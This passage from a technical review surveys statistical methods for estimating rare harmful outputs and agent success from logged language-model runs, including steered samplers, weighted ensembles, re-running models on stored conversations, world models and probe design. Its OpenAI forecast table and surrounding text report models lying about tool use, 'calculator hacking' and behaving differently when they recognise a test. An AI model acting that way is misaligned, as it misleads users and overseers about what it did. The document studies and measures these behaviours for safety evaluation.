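Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, but tested neither. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it decides what to do, so steering only its opening words may have little effect. In a conversation, the weights of the turns multiply. If the evaluator steers the first ten tokens of each reply with α = 0.5, the largest possible weight after five replies is about 10¹⁵. The evaluator would also need a simulated user whose replies resemble those of real people.

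### Splitting and searching over prompts

Liu and colleagues avoid probability ratios by sampling every token from the target. Their method, weighted ensemble, pauses generation at intervals, copies the partial responses that seem to be heading towards harm, and drops some of the others. Copying divides a response's weight among the copies, so the total stays at 1.

For example, suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 0.01, and ten of them look dangerous. The method makes 50 copies in total of those ten, each with a weight of 0.002, and keeps 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.018. If five of the dangerous copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.002, or 1%. Misjudging which responses are dangerous raises the variance of the estimate but does not bias it. The same samples remain usable when the definition of harm changes. In the test with lower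 toxicity thresholds, the versions that grouped responses by the model's internal representations stayed within 3% of the reference.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own implementation of Angell and colleagues' sampler on Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 samples each. The last column of the table shows the spread that direct sampling would have with the same budget, calculated from the binomial distribution.

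| Kind of harm | Rate in 10,000 direct samples | Steered sampler | Weighted ensemble | Expected spread of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% ± 0.6 | 2.2% ± 0.5 | ± 0.5 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% ± 0.7 | 3.2% ± 0.8 | ± 0.6 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

The steered sampler did badly, but the test may not have been fair. Only 2.3% of its samples were harmful in the disinformation test and 1.9% in the hate test. Both rates were lower than the unmodified model's, so the steering had failed to make harmful samples more common. Weighted ensemble was closer to the reference in all three tests. However, for the two more common harms it was no more precise than direct sampling would have been. It was clearly better only for the rarest harm, toxic stories with a probability of about one in 80,000, where its best versions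 were about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

Other methods estimate how often harmful prompts occur instead of fixing the prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token. The model always chooses its most probable token, so the randomness is in the input. The paper's importance sampling methods favour inputs that raise the particular token's score, so the weights apply to inputs instead of responses.

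Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers, on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, and the reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling beat both random sampling and methods that extrapolate from the model's activations. But its estimate is zero unless it samples at least one input that triggers the event. Their error measure is undefined at zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real model would not know.

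Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. Their alternative searches the model's internal activations instead of its text. It divides the rare event into a series of easier steps:

$$P(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\,|\,s\ge L_{k-1})$$

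Here s measures how close an activation is to producing the target token, and the levels L_k rise until the activation produces it. At each level the method discards the activations that score below that level, copies the rest and moves the copies at random. Eight steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in 100 million.

The result is the probability under a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations. The real tails may differ, and the fitted distribution may include activations that no text could produce. The tests again covered only single tokens and models with at most four layers, a much simpler setting than harmful conversations with a modern model.

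They also show that the best method depends on which errors matter most. Their method was less biased overall, but an extrapolation method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates carried a heavier penalty. Wu and Hilton's error measure gives an estimate ten times too low almost five times the penalty of one ten times too high. This seems reasonable for serious harm, where a false alarm usually does less damage than a missed danger.

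### Confidence bounds from old logs

An evaluator who has only old logs cannot choose the sampler, but can still ask how large the harm rate could be. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addresses the corresponding problem for rewards, using runs of other policies to compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected return so that people can judge the policy before using it. For harm we need an upper bound, which is harder to get.

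Let b be the largest weight that any harmful response could have, and V̂ the sample variance of w·f. Two standard inequalities each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mu\le\hat\mu+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}\qquad\text{(Hoeffding)}$$

$$\mu\le\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}\qquad\text{(empirical Bernstein)}$$

Suppose none of 100,000 logged responses is harmful. With b = 8 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound is 3.1% and the Bernstein bound is 0.07%. With b = 1,000, Hoeffding's bound is useless and the Bernstein bound is 8.6%. If the 100,000 harmless responses came from the new model itself, the upper bound would be about 0.003%.

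Both bounds depend on the largest possible weight, which may be much larger than any weight in the logs. Even if we knew that no token ratio could exceed 1.02, the weight of a 1,000-token response could reach about 400 million, which would put both bounds far above 100%. Steered samplers have the same problem. With 1,000 samples and a largest weight of 1,024, the last term of the Bernstein bound alone is nearly 900%, so an estimate from such a sampler can be accurate and still have no useful guarantee.

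Truncating the weights makes b small, but it can only bias the estimate downwards, because harm is never negative. If a harm is much more common under the new model, the estimate can leave out nearly all of it, as in the earlier example with a cap of 8.

For a lower bound on a reward that is never negative, this bias is harmless. Whatever lies below the capped average also lies below the true one. We can use the same fact for harm by putting a lower bound on the rate of harmless responses:

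$$\mu=1-\mathbb{E}_p[1-f]\;\le\;1-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\min(w,c)\,(1-f)\big]$$

This inequality holds even if the old model could never produce some of the new model's responses, because any probability missing from the logs counts as harm. Counting it this way also raises the bound. In the running example, a cap of 8 removes 0.02% of the weight at 1,000 tokens. With 100,000 harmless logged responses, the upper bound is about 0.7% after allowing for sampling error. At 10,000 tokens, the cap removes 32% of the weight, so the bound cannot fall below 32% however many responses are logged.

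### Re-running the new model on stored conversations

An evaluator who can run the new model can use old logs without weights. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Every reply counts equally because the new model wrote all of the text being tested.

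The earlier part of the conversation still comes from the old model. If the new model's replies would have led users to ask different questions, the stored conversations will not include those questions. An exact correction would need the weights of all the earlier replies.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at what happened after release, although they had improved the method in the meantime. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

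| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Forecasts were also too low for eight of the eleven kinds of disallowed content, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

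The forecasts were more useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts gave the right direction in 12 of those cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, gave the right direction in seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 was about as accurate on average as the forecasts.

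To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining error had to come from differences between the test system and the real one, such as how tools behaved. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The turns written by the old model therefore caused limited error, at least between two similar models in the same product. A model with new abilities could change user behavior much more.

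Realistic conversations also make a model less likely to recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that weighting cannot correct. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the re-run conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI reports that accuracy fell most for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where current use differs most from the conversations in WildChat.

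Re-running, like any direct sampling, can miss very rare harms. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

This would bring back importance weights, but they would not degenerate with length. Suppose a screening tool flags 1% of stored conversations as risky, and the evaluator takes half of the sample from those. Each flagged conversation then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, however long the conversation is. If all of the one-in-10-million failures occur in flagged conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would contain about five failures instead of 0.1. The evaluator still has to include unflagged conversations,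 because the estimate would otherwise omit any harm the tool misses.

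## Can logged runs of one agent evaluate another?

Testing a new agent on a live website or codebase can be expensive, and some of its mistakes may be impossible to undo. A company with logs of an older agent would therefore like to estimate from them how well the new one would do. The logs contain complete runs with known outcomes, so the company can in principle do this by applying importance weights to those outcomes.

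A run alternates between text that the agent generates and replies from its environment, such as web pages, tool output or messages from a user. Let a_k be the agent's text in turn k, o_k the reply it receives just before that, and h_k everything in the run up to and including o_k. If e is the probability of a reply, the weight of a run with K turns is

$$\frac{\prod_{k=1}^{K} e(o_k\,|\,h_{k-1},a_{k-1})\;p(a_k\,|\,h_k)}{\prod_{k=1}^{K} e(o_k\,|\,h_{k-1},a_{k-1})\;q(a_k\,|\,h_k)}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}u_k,\qquad u_k=\frac{p(a_k\,|\,h_k)}{q(a_k\,|\,h_k)}$$

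As before, the environment's probabilities cancel only if the environment has not changed since the company collected the logs. If a shop has since changed its prices, for example, these probabilities differ between the numerator and denominator, and a weight that leaves them out is wrong by an unknown factor.

The cancellation removes long web pages from the weight, but every token the agent generated, including its reasoning, still contributes a ratio. A run of 40 turns with 300 generated tokens each has 12,000 ratios. With the token differences of the running example, the log-variance is 4.8, and the log-normal formula gives an ESS of 0.8%, or about eight runs out of a thousand. If the new agent succeeds in 30% of its runs and success is unrelated to the weights, the plain estimate from a thousand logged runs has a standard error of 19 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points from a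 thousand runs of the new agent.

### The classical estimators

Researchers in off-policy evaluation have several ways to reduce this variance. Write W_k for the product of the first k turn ratios, R_k for the reward in turn k, and N for the number of logged runs. Trajectory weighting is the plain estimator, and multiplies a run's total reward by its full weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{traj}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_K^{(i)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k^{(i)}$$

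Per-decision weighting uses the fact that later text cannot affect an earlier reward, so a reward in turn 3 needs only three turn ratios:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}W_k^{(i)}R_k^{(i)}$$

This makes no difference if the only reward comes at the end of the run, as when a checker marks a task done or not done.

Self-normalising the trajectory weights keeps the estimate within the range of observed scores, but it can distort the mix of tasks. Logs often contain only one run per task, because each user asks for something different. If one run has most of the weight, the estimate mainly reflects performance on that run's task.

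A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a value model, which predicts future reward from a partial run. Let Q̂(h,a) be the predicted reward from the current turn onwards after the agent writes a, and let V̂(h) be the average of Q̂ over what the new agent might write:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat V(h_1)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}W_k\big(R_k+\hat V(h_{k+1})-\hat Q(h_k,a_k)\big)\Big]$$

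Everything inside the square brackets refers to run i, and V̂ is zero after the last turn. The estimator is unbiased if either the value model is correct or the weights are exact. With a correct value model, the terms in round brackets average to zero. Exact weights remove, on average, any error in the value model.

Marginal weighting, also called state-visitation weighting, ignores the route by which the agent reached its current situation:

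$$\hat V_{\text{marg}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{d^{\,p}_k(s_k,a_k)}{d^{\,q}_k(s_k,a_k)}\,R_k$$

Here d^p_k(s,a) is the probability that the new agent is in state s and takes action a in turn k, and d^q_k(s,a) is the same probability for the old agent. Suppose the new agent buys something from a certain checkout page in turn 12 in 20% of its runs, and the old agent does so in 10%. The purchase then has a weight of 2, even if the agents differed in every earlier turn. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) shows that the ratio d^p_k/d^q_k equals the average of W_k over all the old agent's runs that reach that state and action in turn k.

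### The curse of horizon

The "curse of horizon" is the growth of the variance with the number of steps. For agents that keep returning to the same kinds of states, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the K-th root of W_K tends to exp(−c), where c is the average KL divergence per step of the old agent from the new one. The average weight is still 1, so a few rare runs must have enormous weights. Under some further conditions, the variance of trajectory weighting grows at least exponentially with K.

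Marginal weighting can avoid this, because its variance grows no faster than K² if the state and action ratios are bounded and known exactly. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total reward can be as large as K, so the error need not grow relative to the total.

Per-decision weighting has the same guarantee only under much stronger conditions. One of them discounts rewards by a factor γ at each step and requires that γ times the largest possible step ratio be at most 1. If a step ratio can reach 1.1, γ can be at most about 0.91, so a reward in turn 40 counts for less than 3% of the same reward in turn 1.

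Over a fixed number of steps, dropping ratios from the product can increase the variance. Suppose the agent earns one point in the first turn of every run and loses it in the second. The total is always zero, so trajectory weighting gives zero whatever the weights are. Per-decision weighting gives W_1 − W_2, which averages zero but varies from run to run. In one of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill's two-step examples, with rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is 0.23 for trajectory weighting, 0.27 for per-decision weighting and 0.32 for marginal weighting, even with exact ratios. Each weighted reward may vary less, but the weighted rewards in different turns can become more strongly correlated, which raises the variance of their sum.

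Per-decision weighting provably cannot do worse if the cumulative ratio is positively correlated with the weighted reward. This should happen when the new agent is close to optimal, because it then favours runs with high rewards. However, an evaluator usually does not know in advance whether the new agent is good.

### What text agents lack

Marginal weighting needs states that recur, but an agent's next step can depend on its whole history, so the state has to include that history. Two long runs almost never contain the same text, and only one sequence of steps leads to each history. The average of W_k over that one sequence is W_k itself, so marginal weighting reduces to per-decision weighting.

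An evaluator could define the state more coarsely, for example as the current web page and the contents of the shopping cart. The estimate is then correct only if the expected reward for a given state and action is the same for both agents. This condition can easily fail, for example when both agents submit a form from the same page but only one had filled it in correctly.

Doubly robust estimation needs an accurate value model, because the weights multiply the model's errors. In the running example, the root mean square of W_40 is 11, so an error of 0.1 in the last prediction contributes about 1.1 per run, when success is worth 1. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports doubly robust estimates as large as 6 × 10²⁰ for a task with scores between 0 and 1.

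The value model also has to average its predictions over the actions the new agent might take. Liu, Xiong and colleagues could not get a probability for every possible action from a language model, so their value model assumed that the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. An evaluator who can run the new agent could instead sample several next steps from it at each stored history and average the value model's predictions for those steps.

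All the estimators that use turn ratios also need the old agent's probabilities. These may be unavailable if a company has deleted the old model or used it through a service that does not report probabilities.

### Weighting the action instead of the wording

Many different texts can lead to the same tool call. If the environment sees only the call, the evaluator can ignore differences in wording and use the ratio of the two agents' probabilities for the call itself. The probability of a call c is a sum over all the texts that produce it:

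$$p(c\,|\,h)=\sum_{a\,\text{that produces}\,c}p(a\,|\,h)$$

The ratio for the call is the average of the ratios for the texts that produce it, weighted by how likely the old agent was to write each one. Averaging never increases the mean square, so using the call's ratio makes the weights in a turn more even or leaves them unchanged.

The gain can be large. Suppose the agent chooses between two calls in each of 40 turns. The old agent chooses each call half the time, and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, with a mean square of 1.04. Over 40 turns the mean square grows to 1.04⁴⁰ ≈ 4.8, so the ESS is about 21% of the number of runs. A thousand logged runs are equivalent to about 208 runs of the new agent, compared with eight when the weights include every token's ratio.

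The drawback is that a call's probability is a sum over all the texts that could contain it, which are too many to add up, so the evaluator has to estimate it. One way is to sample 100 new responses from each agent at every stored history and count the calls. In the example, the noise in these counts would reduce the ESS from 21% to about 9%. It would also bias the plain estimate, because the reciprocal of an estimated probability is, on average, higher than the reciprocal of the true one. The excess is about 1% per turn, which over 40 turns raises the average weight from 1 to about 1.5. Self-normalisation would remove most of this bias.

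Weighting only the calls also assumes that wording has no effect beyond the call. The weights correct the choice of calls, but the text around each call still comes from the old agent. The estimate therefore describes a hybrid that makes the new agent's choices and writes the old agent's notes. This is harmless if the notes do not influence later choices, but it is a serious problem if the new agent's main advantage is better notes, or if users read and react to the text.

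Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe two logged runs that show how loosely text and action can be connected. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent wrote that a product did not match the request, then bought it anyway and got the maximum score. The shop responded only to the click. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent tried to go to a garbage can where it already was. The software replaced the disallowed command with "go to cabinet 1".

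The ALFWorld example also shows how scoring the wrong text can distort a weight. The agent may have given the words "go to cabinet 1" a tiny probability, although its actual output was certain to become that command. Using that tiny probability in the denominator can make the weight enormous without justification. Liu, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they computed their weights this way, from the text of the logged command.

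### A health coach, evaluated turn by turn

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied action-level weights to a chatbot that gave seven students health advice based on data from their devices. The logs contained 350 turns in 23 sessions, and the students rated 280 of the turns. In each turn, the coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and its answer could be concise or detailed. The weight of a turn is

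$$w=\frac{p(\text{tool})}{\hat q(\text{tool})}\times\frac{p(\text{style})}{\hat q(\text{style})}$$

Each turn therefore has two ratios, however long the answer is. At most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the cap of 50.

Ozolcer and Bae estimated the old coach's probabilities, q̂, with classifiers trained on the logs. The predicted probabilities for tool choice differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size could turn a true probability of 0.30 into an estimate of 0.14, which would more than double the weight.

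The study estimated the objective score, which covers tool results and engagement, with self-normalised weights. It estimated user satisfaction with a single-turn doubly robust estimator, adding a weight to correct for missing ratings. A policy of always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using a tool scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198.

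However, never using a tool scored higher on each part separately, with 0.328 against 0.229 for the objective score and −0.623 against −0.654 for satisfaction. The relative weight of tool results and satisfaction in the total varies with a user's health literacy, so the ranking depends on how those weights are chosen.

The averages also hid differences between users. Always using a tool appeared to reduce satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. There were seven students in four groups, so this result may describe only one or two people.

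Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn given the conversation so far, and do not claim to estimate a policy's value over whole conversations. A coach that always used tools would soon be having different conversations from those in the logs, and the data could hardly support an estimate of its value over whole conversations. Sessions averaged about 15 turns. If the coach decided whether to use a tool by a fair coin flip in each turn, only about one 15-turn session in 33,000 would have a tool in every turn.

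### When the environment includes other agents

When agents share a conversation, each agent's environment includes the others. The probabilities of the other agents' messages cancel from the weight only if those agents have not changed. If a developer has updated three agents, the weight of a run includes the token ratios of all three.

*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in training, where developers often update agents one after another using runs collected before the first update. By the last agent's update, those runs no longer represent the current team. The paper proves that the penalty in its guarantee grows with the square of the number of agents if developers reuse the old runs, but only linearly if they collect fresh runs before each update.

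They also limit each update to an average KL divergence of 0.01 per message. Suppose a run has 60 messages, 20 from each of three agents, and each update reaches this limit. By the log-normal formula, the ESS of the old runs falls to 67% after one agent is updated, 45% after two and 30% after all three.

Xie and colleagues estimated an update's benefit from the old runs and from fresh ones, then measured the gap between the two estimates. The table shows this gap for teams of three 8-billion-parameter models, along with each team's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

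| Training method | Gap between old and fresh runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs before every update, limited updates | 0.08 | 88.1% |
| Fresh runs before every second update | 0.18 | 79.3% |
| Old runs for all three updates | 0.31 | 71.1% |
| No limit on the size of updates | 0.42 | 68.3% |

With smaller models, the gap from reusing old runs grew almost with the square of the number of agents. At eight agents, accuracy on another mathematics test was 58.7% with old runs and 87.9% with fresh ones. Collecting fresh runs took only about 11% more tokens in the three-agent experiment. These results are a good reason to collect new runs when doing so is safe and takes little extra compute. They do not show how well weights would have corrected the old runs, because Xie and colleagues resampled specifically to avoid long products of ratios.

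### Simulating the environment

A company can also use the logs to train a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to an action. The new agent then acts in the environment the model simulates, and its average score there is the estimate. This method needs no importance weights and no probabilities from the old agent.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues' world model, ADWM, represents each observation as a list of numbers. To simulate a reply, it starts with random noise and removes it in 50 steps, using the history and the agent's latest action. An adapter converts the result into a form the new agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the run has ended.

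ADWM also steers each simulated reply towards situations in which the new agent's later actions would be likely. The derivation of this step is questionable because it starts from the importance weight but drops the old agent's probabilities. With those probabilities included, the average remaining weight is exactly 1 after any reply, so it gives no reason to favour any reply. A real environment's replies are also not adjusted to suit the agent's future behaviour. Removing the steering nevertheless made the rankings much less accurate on WebShop and slightly less accurate on ScienceWorld, a text-based benchmark of simple science experiments.

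ADWM was tested on five versions of each agent, which took random actions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their steps. Each method's estimates were used to rank the five versions, and this ranking was compared with the ranking by real scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means they are reversed. Over six comparisons, the average correlation was 0.82 for ADWM, 0.48 for self-normalised weighting, −0.15 for doubly robust estimation and −0.61 for trajectory weighting.

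The weighting methods were unlikely to work here. At 50% random actions, the log-weights of runs ranged from −35 to 35, so the weights spanned as many as 30 orders of magnitude. The old agents also always chose their most probable token. Their real probabilities were therefore 1 for the action they took and 0 for all others, which violates the support condition. Self-normalised weighting still matched or beat ADWM in three of the six comparisons, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute this to rounding of extremely small weights.

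A high correlation in this test is also easy to get, because random actions nearly always make an agent worse. A rule that ranks the versions by their share of random actions does very well without using any data. The table shows how this rule and ADWM perform on the five comparisons that each involve a single agent, along with real and predicted scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions in HotpotQA require several documents to answer.

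| Task | Real score, no random actions | Predicted | Real score, all random actions | Predicted | ADWM's rank correlation | Rank correlation of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
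| WebShop | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The simple rule averages 0.93 and ADWM 0.82. Liu, Xiong and colleagues recognised a similar problem in one of their baselines. Its predictions fell automatically as the share of random actions rose, which gave it correlations near 0.9 everywhere until they corrected it. Their sixth comparison is more informative because it ranks versions of two different agents together. ADWM reached 0.81 in it and self-normalised weighting 0.13, though much of the variation still came from random actions.

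The predicted scores are far too high. For the second ALFWorld agent, ADWM predicted a score of 0.78 when actions were entirely random, but random actions never succeeded in the real environment. An error shared by all versions does not affect their ranking, so a simulator like this could still help to choose between agents, but a company could not use it to judge whether an agent is good enough to deploy.

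World models reduce variance but introduce model error. The weighted estimate in the 40-turn example had a standard error of 19 percentage points, so a simulator with a smaller error would be the better choice. ADWM's errors in the table, however, range from about 30 to 78 points. Simulators also become less reliable as runs get longer. If 2% of simulated replies are seriously wrong, about 55% of 40-turn runs will contain at least one such reply.

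The ESS does not detect model error. Every simulated run has equal weight, so the ESS is at its maximum even if the simulation is useless. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent relation between the world model's prediction losses on held-out data and the accuracy of its estimates. When they halved the length of the list that represents each observation, the ranking on WebShop reversed completely (a correlation of −1). Only real runs could reveal such a failure. The researchers suggest ranking agents with ADWM, then doing a small number of real runs with the most promising agents or those that are hardest to tell apart.

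### Choosing where to collect new runs

A small budget of real runs is more useful if it covers situations that the logs lack. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these situations audit blind spots and design extra runs, or probes, to reach them. Their method, CAD, chooses a probe policy that minimises

$$\Psi=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\,p}(s,a)^2}{(1-\alpha)\,d^{\,q}(s,a)+\alpha\,d^{\,\text{probe}}(s,a)}$$

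where each d is the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and α is the share of probes among all the runs. Ψ is one plus the chi-square divergence of the new agent from the combined data.

Suppose the new agent spends 20% of its time in a situation that takes up 0.1% of the logs, and the logs otherwise match its behaviour. Ψ is then about 41, giving an ESS of 2.5%. More logs from the old agent would not change that percentage. If a tenth of all runs are instead probes that spend half their time in that situation and otherwise behave like the new agent, Ψ falls to about 1.5 and the ESS rises to 68%.

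CAD has to estimate how the environment works and how often the new agent would reach each state. It therefore collects probes in three rounds, updating its estimates after each. It then computes the final estimate by applying marginal weights to the logs and probes together.

Li, Bi and Ding first tested CAD in a grid of 15 squares, where the new agent's true score was 3.0. With 100 logged runs and no probes, the typical error of marginal weighting was also about 3.0, no better than guessing zero. Five probes chosen by CAD reduced it to 0.29, and five runs of the new agent to 0.86. With 200 instead of five, the errors were 0.06 and 0.08, respectively. Per-decision weighting of 200 logged runs had a typical error of 41.

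In a simulated moon landing and in most tests with recorded traffic from the self-driving company Waymo, CAD also did better than running the new agent. But with 500 logged drives and 100 probes, running the new agent gave a smaller error. The main comparisons omit the simplest alternative, which is to ignore the logs and average the scores of the new agent's own runs.

None of these tests involved a text agent. CAD divided traffic situations into 40 groups and driving actions into 25. A coding agent's situation includes the files it has changed, the errors it has seen and the plan it has written, and there is no obvious way to sort such situations into a few dozen groups. If one group mixes situations with different expected rewards, the estimate can be biased, and more data does not reduce the term for this in Li, Bi and Ding's error bound. Probes also have to act in the real environment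 or in a reliable simulator, so they reduce the number of live tests but do not eliminate them.
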